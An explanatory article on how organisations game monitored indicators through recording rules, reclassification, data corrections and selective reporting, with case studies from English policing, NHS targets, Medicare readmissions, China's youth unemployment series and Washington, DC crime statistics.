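# How monitored indicators are gamed through reporting rules and data corrections

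## How a reported number is made, and why those judged by it may alter it

Governments, regulators and funders judge many organisations by numbers, such as the share of patients a hospital treats within a set time, the share of burglaries a police force solves, or the average exam result at a school. These numbers are monitored indicators. The monitor is the outside party that collects, checks or publishes the indicator. The monitored body is the organisation or state that the monitor judges, and it often keeps the records from which the number is calculated.

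A reported number may improve because the organization did better work, or because someone changed the definition of what counts, altered or deleted individual records, replaced a figure after publication, or published only the good results. This uncertainty arises wherever money, jobs or a permission depend on a figure that the interested party supplies, which now includes safety tests that companies publish of their own AI models. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know how the number is produced and what the organization gains by altering it.

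### From an event to a published figure

A reported crime figure starts with an event. In a hypothetical police district, a householder comes home to find the back door open and a camera gone, and calls the police. An officer may or may not record the complaint. If there is a record, someone categorises it, perhaps as burglary, theft or criminal damage, and later marks it as solved or unsolved. At the end of the year a statistician adds up the records into totals, and the force publishes a figure based on them. Months later it may issue a revision, which is a change to a published figure. The series then has two vintages, one for each publication date.

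A recording rule governs these steps by defining, in writing, what to count, in which category, and from which moment. The starting moment matters most when the indicator is a length of time. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's National Health Service (NHS), notes that it was ambiguous when the clock started for an ambulance call.

Suppose the monitor watches the force's clearance rate, the share of recorded burglaries that police solve. The table shows the rate at each step of the chain, using invented numbers.

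| Stage | What happens | Solved | Counted | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Burglars break into 1,000 homes and the police solve 200 cases | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Record | Officers write nothing down for 100 complaints that offer no suspect | 200 | 900 | 22.2% |
| Category | Officers enter 100 unsolved break-ins as theft or criminal damage | 200 | 800 | 25.0% |
| Category | A burglar in custody confesses to 40 old cases that were not his | 240 | 800 | 30.0% |
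| Total | The statistician leaves out 50 cases still open at the end of the year | 240 | 750 | 32.0% |
| Revision | After publication the force deletes 30 unsolved cases as duplicates | 240 | 720 | 33.3% |

The rate has risen by two-thirds, although the force has caught no more burglars. The force can also choose what to publish. If it solved 36 per cent of the counted cases in the first half of the year and 28 per cent in the second, it can put only the first figure in its press release. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some cases, measures or results and not others, depending on how they look.

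Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) collected precedents for several of these steps from American policing. Some police departments under pressure over their clearance rates left some complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving them. This was hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed. Campbell also cited Skolnick's (1966) finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell added that under-recording and the downgrading of offences to less serious classes distorted crime rates during President Nixon's crackdown on crime.

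### Gaming, error, repair and redefinition

Almost every line of the table also has an innocent explanation. The 30 deleted cases may really have been duplicates, and some of the 100 break-ins may have been thefts from an open garage. The same change in a number can have four different causes.

An error is an unintended departure from the recording rule. If no one gains from mistakes in one direction, errors should fall both above and below the true figure. A correction is a change to individual records, such as deleting a duplicate or moving a case to another category, and it counts as honest repair if it brings the record closer to what happened. A redefinition changes the recording rule. The monitor may have good reasons for it, but figures from before and after the change are not comparable, and the point where the rule changes is called a break in series. Gaming is improving the indicator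 in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the monitor wants to measure.

People can game a target without making false entries. When the British government set a target for family doctors to see their patients within 48 hours, some surgeries stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead, which they could do while keeping accurate records. A voter raised the practice with Prime Minister Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. Records can also be wrong because of honest mistakes. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Bevan and Hood relate that some adjustments were made by junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure, while others appeared to be deliberate misstatements, although both involved the same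 kind of change to a list.

A body can also game an indicator by making corrections that are each accurate. Suppose the 750 burglaries in the table include 30 duplicates among the unsolved cases and 15 among the solved ones. If the force deletes all 45, the clearance rate falls from 32.0 to 31.9 per cent. If it looks for duplicates only among the unsolved cases, the rate rises to 33.3 per cent, and an auditor who checks the deleted records will find nothing wrong with any of them. The error is in searching only the unsolved cases, so the auditor also has to examine the records the force left alone.

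### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known statements describe what happens to an indicator under pressure, and the older in print comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, and each chose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed a law to describe this. It holds that a pattern seen in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law.

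In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The version most people now quote, that a measure loses its worth once it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement, which is much broader than the original. Goodhart also warns that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it was met, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome.

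Campbell, a psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, presented a version of his paper in May 1974 and published it in December 1976. He wrote that the more heavily people rely on a numerical social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A police force corrupts the indicator when it leaves complaints out of its records. When a court gives a burglar a shorter sentence because his confessions improve the clearance rate, the administration of justice is also corrupted.

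Part of Campbell's evidence came from Chicago, where people trusted the census but distrusted the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He attributed this to the fact that votes decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He said most of his evidence was anecdotal, and he put his laws forward "at least for the U.S. scene". Neither law can be used to measure the distortion or establish whether it has occurred in a given case, but both give investigators reason to check for it, especially in the figures with the most at stake.

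### What a met target can hide

Bevan and Hood set out what a monitor must assume to take a met target at face value. They studied the star ratings that the Department of Health introduced in England in 2001. Each NHS organisation received a published annual score based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor scores were at greater risk of being sacked. Reported results improved dramatically. At the end of March 2003, England reported virtually no patients waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. None of those three had star ratings.

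Reading this as success requires two assumptions. One is that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole, which Bevan and Hood call synecdoche. A few indicators are "dials", which measure performance directly. More are "tin openers", which are useful for starting an inquiry but may mislead by themselves. Other important work produces no usable data or isn't covered by the targets. A 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues, which Bevan and Hood cite, found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

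The other assumption is that gaming stays rare, and this depends on who the providers are. Bevan and Hood distinguish four types.

- "Saints" disclose their own failings. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
- "Honest triers" volunteer nothing, but they do not touch up the data either. The Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to hide very high death rates in its heart surgery for children.
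- "Reactive gamers" broadly share the monitor's aims and still game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity, like the surgeries with the 48-hour appointment book.
- "Rational maniacs" do not share the aims at all and manipulate data to conceal what they do. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients.

A monitor that does not know how many providers of each type it faces cannot tell four situations apart when the figures show a target as met:

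1. All is well, in the measured work and in the rest.
2. The organisation does well on what the monitor measures, at the cost of unacceptably poor work where nobody measures.
3. The measured performance looks fine, but the actions behind it run against the purpose of the target.
4. The organisation missed the target and concealed this, by exploiting an ambiguous definition or by making up data.

The second situation can do the most harm, even when every record is true. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that 25 patients had lost their sight over two years as a result, and that this was probably an underestimate.

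The mix of types can also shift. Bevan and Hood suggest, by analogy with Gresham's law that bad money drives out good, that saints and honest triers learn that they lose out by not gaming and start gaming too. They could not say how far this had gone in England, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. The studies they cite, some of ambulance services, found gaming in anywhere from 7 to 33 per cent of organisations. They considered it "not proven" that gamers were a minority, and judged that the star ratings had probably increased the share of gamers.

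Ratchet effects and threshold effects are two of the three patterns of gaming that Bevan and Hood take from the history of Soviet planning. Ratchet effects arise when the monitor bases next year's target on this year's result, which gives a manager who expects to stay a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote Alec Nove's 1958 remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Threshold effects arise when everyone faces the same target. Those below it have a reason to improve and those above it have a reason to slacken, so results cluster near the target. An excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a target is called bunching, and it can come from real changes in work as well as from altered records.

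In the third pattern, output distortion, the body reaches the target by sacrificing something important that nobody measures. Campbell gives the example of Soviet factories, which made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, when planners measured output by weight, and their easiest, such as the smallest nails, when planners counted items. A monitor cannot simply remove these effects by redesigning its targets. If it replaces a common target with individual ones based on past results, it weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, and the reverse change does the opposite.

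### The incentive

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general economic account of output distortion. It studies an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. Paying for the measurable task makes the worker try harder at it, but also draws attention away from everything else. If teachers are paid by test scores, they may neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in favor of the narrow skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as it becomes harder to measure the others that compete for the worker's time. A fixed wage that ignores the measured results can be the best contract, even where the measure is objective and workers respond strongly to pay.

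They also point to two remedies other than pay. An employer can restrict the competing activities, or divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their framework also covers measures that respond to activities the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounting figures. A footnote in their article describes a simpler case, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to raise her own performance rating.

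A small model, much simpler than theirs, makes the choice between working and falsifying explicit. A body can add real improvement *e* and false improvement *m*, and the monitor sees only the sum. The effort required is *e*²/2*a* + *m*²/2*b*, so real improvement is easier when *a* is large, and falsification is easier when *b* is large. Each gets harder as the body does more of it. The next unit of real improvement takes *e*/*a* of effort, and the next false unit takes *m*/*b*.

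Suppose first that the monitor pays *w* for every reported unit. The body adds units of each kind until the next one costs as much as it earns, so it chooses *e* = *wa* real units and *m* = *wb* false ones. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, a payment of 1 brings 3 real units and 1 false one, and a payment of 2 brings 6 real units and 2 false ones. Doubling the payment doubles both, so the false share of the reported gain stays at a quarter. Falsification can therefore rise along with real work, and a monitor who discovers the 2 false units should not conclude that the incentive failed.

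Now suppose the monitor pays a single bonus only if the reported improvement reaches a target *T*. The cheapest way to reach it is to mix real and false units in the ratio *a* to *b*, at a total cost of *T*²/(2(*a* + *b*)). The body will meet the target if the bonus at least covers this cost. With *T* = 8, the cost is 64/8 = 8, so a bonus of 9 is enough, and the body delivers *e* = 6 and *m* = 2.

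Suppose that audits then make falsification four times as expensive, so that *b* falls to 0.25. The cost of reaching 8 rises to 64/6.5, or about 9.85. That is more than the bonus of 9, so the body stops trying and produces neither the 2 false units nor the 6 real ones. The target had been worth pursuing only because part of it could be faked, since reaching 8 by real improvement alone would have cost 64/6, or about 10.67. Under payment by the unit, the same audit would have cut the false units from 2 to 0.5 and left the 6 real ones unchanged.

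Auditing the records can still be worthwhile if the monitor also lowers the target. If it lowers the target to 7.6 when the audits begin, compliance costs the body about 8.9, and the body takes the bonus. It delivers roughly 7.0 real units and reports another 0.6 that are false. Real improvement is then higher than before the audits, but the reported figure is lower, so anyone judging by the indicator would mistake the change for a decline.

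These results depend on the model's assumptions. Real effort falls to zero only because the bonus is all or nothing and the body has no other reason to improve; conscientious doctors would keep treating patients even if a bonus were out of reach. The model leaves out any dislike of lying as well. The false share is constant because both costs have the same quadratic shape. If the cost of each further false unit rose more steeply, say because large fabrications are harder to hide, the share would shrink as the payment grew. The model also treats the two costs as separate, so when the monitor pays by the unit, falsifying takes no time away from real work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that tasks compete for the same attention, in which case falsification can crowd out real work even under payment by the unit.

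### How much people lie when it pays

That last omission matters, because the evidence for such a dislike is strong. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 experimental studies covering 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. In most of these studies, a subject rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the outcome, and receives more money for a higher report. Researchers can't prove that an individual lied, but they know what an honest group would report on average.

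In experiments that paid people according to the outcome they reported, subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top prize of one dollar, subjects would have averaged 50 cents if all had reported honestly and a dollar if all had cared only about money and claimed the best outcome. They averaged 62 cents. Raising the stakes, which ran from a few cents to 50 dollars, hardly changed this. Those who lied often did so in moderation. In the die-roll studies, people reported both the best and the second-best outcomes more often than chance would produce.

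The model can include such a dislike by subtracting an amount *k* from the body's gain on each false unit. The body then falsifies nothing until the payment *w* exceeds *k*, and *b*(*w* − *k*) units after that. With *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *k* = 1, a payment of 1 produces no falsification, a payment of 2 produces a false share of one-seventh, and a payment of 4 produces one-fifth. Weak incentives would therefore be safe, and stronger ones progressively less so. The experiments do not support this prediction, since higher stakes barely increased lying in them. They do not support the original version either, in which falsification rises in proportion to the payment.

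Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 subjects to find out why people refrain from lying. Subjects overstated significantly less when a computer drew the outcome and the experimenters could later see it. When the chance of the high-paying outcome rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share who overstated their result rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a good result no longer looked suspicious. Changing what subjects believed about other people's reports had no detectable effect. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive is more useful to a monitor, who can make it hard to lie without damaging one's reputation.

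The finding about other people's reports fits poorly with Bevan and Hood's idea that gaming spreads, but does not refute it. In their account, honest providers start gaming because they lose ratings and jobs by staying honest, whereas no subject in these experiments lost anything when others lied.

An organisation with a recording system differs even more from a person reporting a die roll. Abeler and colleagues deliberately chose a setting without audits or strategic interaction, in which one person knows the truth and decides whether to report it. In a monitored organisation, a manager writes guidance on doubtful cases, a clerk applies it, and a statistician adds up the results. The correct entry can also be less clear than the number on a die. A forced shed door with nothing missing may be an attempted burglary or criminal damage, and the officer has to choose. Staff who would never invent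 a confession can put every such case in the more convenient category for years without thinking of it as lying.

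## Finding out whether the recording rule changed

Whether an officer has recorded too many forced doors as criminal damage depends on the rule in force at the time, and that rule may have changed between one year's figure and the next. The rule is also the easiest thing to check, because a change to it usually comes with a date and a document, while a change of habit in a police station may leave no such record.

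An investigator first obtains the recording rule in force at each date being compared, along with guidance notes and any changes to forms or software. The investigator then lists every difference in what counts, how each case is categorised, when measurement starts and what is excluded. Changes in timing are easy to overlook. Police in England and Wales must classify a crime when they record it, according to the glossary of *Crime recording* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary. If a new rule let them wait until the end of the investigation, cases would move between categories even if crime stayed the same.

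To find out how much the changes on such a list could have moved the figure, the investigator takes the individual records for one period and calculates the indicator under both rules. *Impact of the method of calculating 30-day readmission rate after hospitalization* does this for a register of heart-failure patients in the Vancouver area, using many combinations of rules to calculate how often patients returned to hospital within 30 days. The rates range from 18.8 to 29.9 per cent. Much of the spread comes from how the rules treat patients with several admissions. The rate is at least 24.0 per cent when every admission starts a new 30-day count, and at most 22.7 per cent when only one admission per patient does. Starting the count on the day after discharge has a much smaller effect, adding about 0.2 percentage points to the rate of return for heart failure itself.

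### Splicing the two series

Sometimes a monitor runs the old and new rules side by side for a while. This overlap lets anyone splice the series, which means putting both parts on the same basis. Suppose a yearly count rises from 100,000 under the old rule to 121,000 under the new one. For one quarter, the clerks recorded everything under both rules and counted 25,000 under the old rule and 27,500 under the new.

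| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 121 / 100 | 1.21 |
| Effect of the rule | 27.5 / 25 | 1.10 |
| Real change | 1.21 / 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Second year's count under the old rule | 121 / 1.10 | 110 |

The real rise is 10 per cent. Subtracting the rule's 10 per cent from the total rise of 21 per cent would give 11, which is slightly too high because the two effects multiply. The new rule adds a tenth to a count that has already grown by a tenth. The error grows with larger changes. If the rule doubled the count and crime also doubled, the total would rise by 300 per cent, and subtraction would give a real rise of 200 per cent instead of 100.

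The calculation assumes that the quarter is typical. Officers who are still learning a new rule may apply it only half the time, in which case the factor measured in the overlap would be 1.05 and the investigator would put the real rise at 15 per cent. Small numbers also make the result uncertain. If the quarter contained only 250 cases under the old rule and 275 under the new, the 25 extra cases could by chance have been anywhere from about 15 to 35. The rule's factor would then lie between 1.06 and 1.14, and so would the factor for the real rise.

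The investigator should not apply a factor calculated for the total to its parts, since a rule that adds minor assaults to the count does not change the burglary count. For a ratio such as the clearance rate, the investigator has to splice the numerator and denominator separately.

### When there is no overlap

If nobody recorded the same period under both rules, the effect of the change can be estimated by comparison with units that kept the old rule. Suppose the count rose by 21 per cent in districts that adopted the new rule and by 10 per cent in districts that did not. Dividing 1.21 by 1.10 again gives a rule effect of 1.10, meaning a 10 per cent increase in the count. This estimate is valid only if crime would have grown equally fast in both groups, and some districts may have adopted the rule early because their crime was growing.

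Another substitute is a category that the rule did not affect, or one broad enough to contain all the cases that moved. MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, needed such a category after coding instructions changed in 2016. Hospitals had to start recording some patients with both a lung infection and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) under COPD, when they might previously have recorded them under pneumonia. The yearly figures in *MedPAC evaluation of Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Stensland, 2019) show that the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge then rose for both diseases.

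| Deaths within 30 days of discharge | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| COPD | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Both together | 14.0% | 13.9% |

Both rates could rise while the combined rate fell because the patients who moved were probably at lower risk than other pneumonia patients and at higher risk than other COPD patients. MedPAC therefore trusted the combined rate. Merging categories is safe only if cases move within the merged group. Here COPD gained 71,000 admissions while pneumonia lost 50,000, and the other 21,000 may have been real growth or may have come from outside the two categories. A category that the recording change did not affect has a different weakness. It may not represent the rest, just as a fall in murders is weak evidence of a fall in shoplifting.

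The investigator can also look for a jump on the day the rule took effect. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* examines insurance records for an average of 22 million Americans a month around October 2015, when the country's doctors switched almost overnight to a new system of diagnosis codes. The broadest groups of diagnoses showed no large jumps, although there were enough records for the tests to detect small breaks in most groups. An investigator using this method will mistake the effects of anything else that happened at the same time for effects of the rule, and will miss much of the rule's effect if people adopt it gradually.

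An independent survey does not rely on the organisation's records, but it has its own gaps. A survey of crime victims, for example, cannot cover murder, often leaves out businesses, and usually has too few respondents to judge a single police force.

### Police-recorded crime in England and Wales

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, changed its counting rules in April 1998 and published totals under both the old and new rules for the year to March 1999, which provided a true overlap. The new rules added offences, including common assault, to the list that police forces had to count, and put more emphasis on counting one crime per victim. The total was about 4.5 million crimes under the old rules and 5.1 million under the new, a factor of 1.14. Recorded violence against the person more than doubled, because many of the added offences fell into that category. Correcting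 the violence figures by the overall factor of 1.14 would therefore have left a large apparent rise in violence that was due to the rule change.

In April 2002 all forces adopted the National Crime Recording Standard. It required officers to record a crime if the victim's account probably amounted to one in law and they had no credible evidence to the contrary. Home Office statisticians estimated that this raised the first year's total by about 10 per cent. Recorded crime rose by 7 per cent that year, so the underlying count fell by about 3 per cent (1.07 / 1.10 = 0.97). Some forces had adopted the standard early and others were slow to comply, so its effect was spread over several years. Together the two changes raised the count by about a quarter (1.14 × 1.10 = 1.25), though that figure includes the errors in both estimates.

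A written rule also has no effect on complaints that officers never record. James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police officer, claimed in 2013 that police across the country manipulated crime figures to keep them low. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* reports that shortly afterwards, in January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its "National Statistics" quality mark from the police figures. They remained official statistics. The agenda published by the UK Statistics Authority (2014) shows that in May its advisory committee on crime statistics discussed a parliamentary report, "Caught red-handed", and a workshop on the divergence between police figures and the crime survey.

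The police inspectorate, HMIC, then examined over 8,000 reports of crime from November 2012 to October 2013 to see whether officers had recorded them as the rules required. Its November 2014 release, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, put under-recording at 19 per cent, or more than 800,000 crimes a year. HuffPost UK reported that the share was 26 per cent for sexual offences and that one in five decisions to cancel a rape record was wrong.

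The inspection did not establish how much of this was deliberate. The inspectorate also surveyed over 17,000 officers and staff. Among those who made recording decisions, 39 per cent said that performance and other pressures affected them, according to Public Sector Executive. The same article says that the inquiry rejected claims that officers were pressured to manipulate figures. The police chiefs' response, NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), listed workload, "target culture", poor supervision and a lack of understanding of the rules among the causes.

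If a police force records 81 of every 100 crimes reported to it and then starts to record them all, its figure rises by 23 per cent (100/81 = 1.23) with no increase in crime. For sexual offences, which were recorded less often, the rise would be 35 per cent. The inspectorate later estimated that the share of reported crime that forces recorded correctly rose from 80.5 per cent in 2014 to 92.4 per cent by 2023, enough to raise the count by 15 per cent. Recorded violence more than doubled between the years to March 2014 and March 2020, partly because of better recording and partly because of newly counted offences, while the national crime survey showed no such rise. Anyone judging chief constables by recorded violence in those years would have penalised those who improved their recording most.

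The police figures had still not regained the quality mark in 2025, and the Office for National Statistics still preferred the survey for long-term trends in common crimes. The recording rules changed again in 2023. When a victim reports harassment or stalking together with another offence by the same person, forces now generally count only the most serious offence. Anyone comparing recorded violence in 2020 and 2025 therefore has to allow for both better recording, which raises the count, and the narrower rule, which lowers it.

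### Hospital readmissions in the United States

In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Penalties began in October 2012 for three conditions: heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Readmission rates fell fastest between the program's creation and the first penalties, which looked like a response to the threat of lower payments.

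The monitor adjusts the reported readmission rate for how ill the patients are. It predicts a rate from their age, sex and recorded diagnoses, divides the actual rate by the prediction, and multiplies the result by the overall average. If the average, the actual rate and the prediction are all 20 per cent, the adjusted rate is also 20 per cent. If hospitals then list more diagnoses for the same patients, the prediction may rise to 21 per cent, which would lower the adjusted rate to about 19 per cent.

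Medical Xpress' *ACA program to reduce hospital readmissions* (2017) describes a University of Michigan study that attributed 63 per cent of the reduction in readmissions to the way hospitals coded diagnoses. That left open whether patients had become sicker or hospitals had exaggerated their illnesses. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found another explanation in a change to the claim form. Until the end of 2010, most hospitals used an electronic format with room for nine or ten diagnosis codes. Medicare encouraged them to switch in January 2011 to one with room for 25.

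In November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15 per cent did, and 70 per cent listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed. Hospitals trying to exaggerate would presumably have added diagnoses to those shorter lists too, which had always had room for more. They would also have had to plan unusually far ahead, because the adjustment relies largely on diagnoses from the year before the admission assessed under the programme.

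To separate the effect of the claim form from changes in the patients, Ody and colleagues calculated the risk adjustment twice for about seven million admissions, once with every available code and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two versions were almost identical until December 2010 and then diverged. Ody and colleagues measured how much faster the rate fell between April 2010 and September 2012 than it had been falling before.

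| Codes in the risk adjustment | Extra fall per year | Extra fall over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| All available codes | 1.04 points | 2.60 points |
| First nine codes | 0.54 points | 1.35 points |
| Difference, due to the longer form | 0.50 points | 1.25 points |

The form therefore explained 48 per cent of the apparent acceleration. This assumes that the first nine codes on a long form are the nine that a hospital would have put on a short one, which nobody can check directly. Ody and colleagues support the assumption by showing that hospitals placed the diagnoses that most affected risk near the top both before and after the switch. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) describes a test by Tsugawa and colleagues, who tried several ways of choosing codes. Patients seemed suddenly sicker when all the codes were used and healthier when eight were chosen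 at random, while measured illness was steadiest with the first eight. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman, Nuliyalu and colleagues, 2019) also reports an abrupt jump in measured illness when the form changed. It reports a smaller rise linked to incentives for electronic records too, but this one was concentrated in the conditions that the programme penalised.

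Researchers also disagree about whether the programme caused the remaining 1.35 points. Earlier studies had noted that rates fell more for penalised conditions and hospitals than for others, but the penalised groups started with higher rates. A drop of one-tenth everywhere would take 2 points off a rate of 20 per cent and only 1 point off a rate of 10 per cent. Ody and colleagues found that the extra fall for penalised conditions was significant in percentage points but disappeared when they compared percentage changes. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as people had thought.

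MedPAC defends the programme using rates that are not risk-adjusted and therefore cannot be lowered by recording more diagnoses. Across all conditions, unplanned readmissions fell from 16.7 per cent in 2010 to 15.6 per cent in 2014, then stayed roughly level. According to MedPAC (2018), rates for the three original conditions fell by between 1.7 and 3.0 points from 2010 to 2016, compared with 0.7 points for conditions outside the programme. MedPAC also argues that hospital patients really had become sicker, because healthier patients were increasingly treated without being admitted. It had first reported an all-condition rate of 15.0 per cent for 2016, but this left out readmissions after the end of the fiscal year. Correcting the rate to 15.6 per cent reduced the fall since 2010 from 1.7 points to 1.1.

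An unadjusted rate can still fall because patients are recorded in a different category. A patient kept in a hospital bed "under observation" does not count as readmitted. A study of nearly nine million hospitalisations, reported by Fierce Healthcare, attributed more than half of the decline in readmissions for the penalised conditions to hospitals reclassifying admissions as observation stays. MedPAC had found that such stays increased only slightly and offset a small share of the improvement.

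Economists disagree about the programme's effect even when they use its own penalty formula. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, used differences in hospitals' exposure to the penalty and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to their response. He estimated that better care explained about half of the decrease and that the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in the working paper *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, examined the threshold above which the penalty grows with each excess readmission. If hospitals respond to the penalty, their later results should bend at that threshold, but the paper found little effect. The evidence for a coding artefact is much firmer than any estimate of the penalties' effect.

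### China's youth unemployment rate

Investigators can repeat the American calculation because Medicare's claims are available for research. China's National Bureau of Statistics has given outsiders much less data. For June 2023 it reported unemployment of 21.3 per cent among people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities, a record. In August it suspended the series, saying that its labour force survey needed improvement. When it resumed publication in January 2024, it no longer counted students, and it reported a rate of 14.9 per cent for December 2023.

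The bureau argued that students' main task is to study, and that grouping students who want part-time work with people who have left education makes it harder to see how the second group is doing. It is reasonable to want to know that, but under the usual international definition, a student without a job who is looking for work and available to start is unemployed.

Leaving students out does not necessarily lower the unemployment rate. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 young people who have or want jobs, 21 are unemployed and 20 are students. If 9 of the students are unemployed, removing the students leaves 12 unemployed out of 80, or 15 per cent. If only 4 are unemployed, it leaves 17 out of 80, or about 21 per cent, almost unchanged. The students' own unemployment rate would show which case applies, but the bureau's announcement did not give it.

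There was no published overlap either, and the two headline figures come from different seasons. Youth unemployment in China usually peaks in summer, when graduates start looking for work. Under the old definition it fell from 19.3 per cent in June 2022 to 16.7 per cent that December. The same proportional fall in 2023 would have brought 21.3 per cent down to about 18.4. On that assumption, the season accounts for 2.9 points of the drop to 14.9, and the new definition for the other 3.5. But those 3.5 points would also include any non-seasonal change in unemployment in the second half of 2023, which the suspended series would have shown.

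Values within the new series can at least be compared with each other. The series reached 18.9 per cent in August 2025, its highest value up to then. That was below the old series' record, but it is not evidence that young people found work more easily than in 2023.

### Crime categories in Washington, DC

In Washington, the argument is about a new offence category and how police used it. The Secure D.C. Act, which the city council passed in 2024, introduced new offences, including endangerment with a firearm, Police1 reports. The police department's public daily crime report covers only nine kinds of felony. It includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not endangerment, so a shooting in which nobody is hit can be counted or left out depending on which offence an officer selects.

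The dispute became national in August 2025, when President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city and took control of its police for a month. Local officials replied that crime had already been falling. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee then interviewed eight current or suspended district commanders and published their findings in December. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders, and sometimes directing them, to keep offences out of the public count. One commander testified that he had reported a shooting as an assault with a dangerous weapon, and that an executive assistant chief replied that it was endangerment. The committee withheld the commanders' names to protect them from retaliation, which also makes their accounts harder to check.

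The US Attorney for the city, Jeanine Pirro, investigated separately and found that police had misclassified a significant number of reports, making crime look lower than it was. Neither she nor the committee found grounds for criminal charges, according to AP's *DC’s inspector general is investigating police crime statistics* (2026). Smith, who had stepped down, denied that anyone had manipulated the statistics during her tenure. Mayor Muriel Bowser said the two reports left "a lot to be desired in terms of evidence and context". House Oversight Democrats argued in their own report, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* (2025), that crime had fallen significantly since 2023 and that the Republicans were covering up the administration's false claims about it.

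The police department's internal affairs inquiry led it to suspend 13 high-ranking officials in May 2026, and they faced possible dismissal. *DC mayor responds to police suspensions over alleged crime stat manipulation* (Lukert, 2026) reports that the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, would not give details of their misconduct. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer* statement, the committee's chairman, James Comer, said the dismissals resulted from his investigation, and he demanded the internal report.

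At the mayor's request, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined the police department's controls on crime data from 2015 to 2025 in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). It found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" but did not conclude that anyone had acted deliberately, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (2026). The department had disbanded its independent review unit in 2013 and, according to The Washington Informer, never replaced it. FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* reports that nobody independent checked that the final category matched the officer's written account, and that the system did not consistently log changes to reports. The police replied that they had trained all members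 in crime classification in March and were setting up a new data unit to review reports regularly.

NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* points out that the inspector general did not test whether the published statistics were accurate. The most independent inquiry therefore left the main question in the dispute unanswered. Police figures show that homicides, which are hard to hide, fell by 32 per cent in 2025 to 127. This supports the claim that serious violence declined, but it cannot show how much assaults declined.

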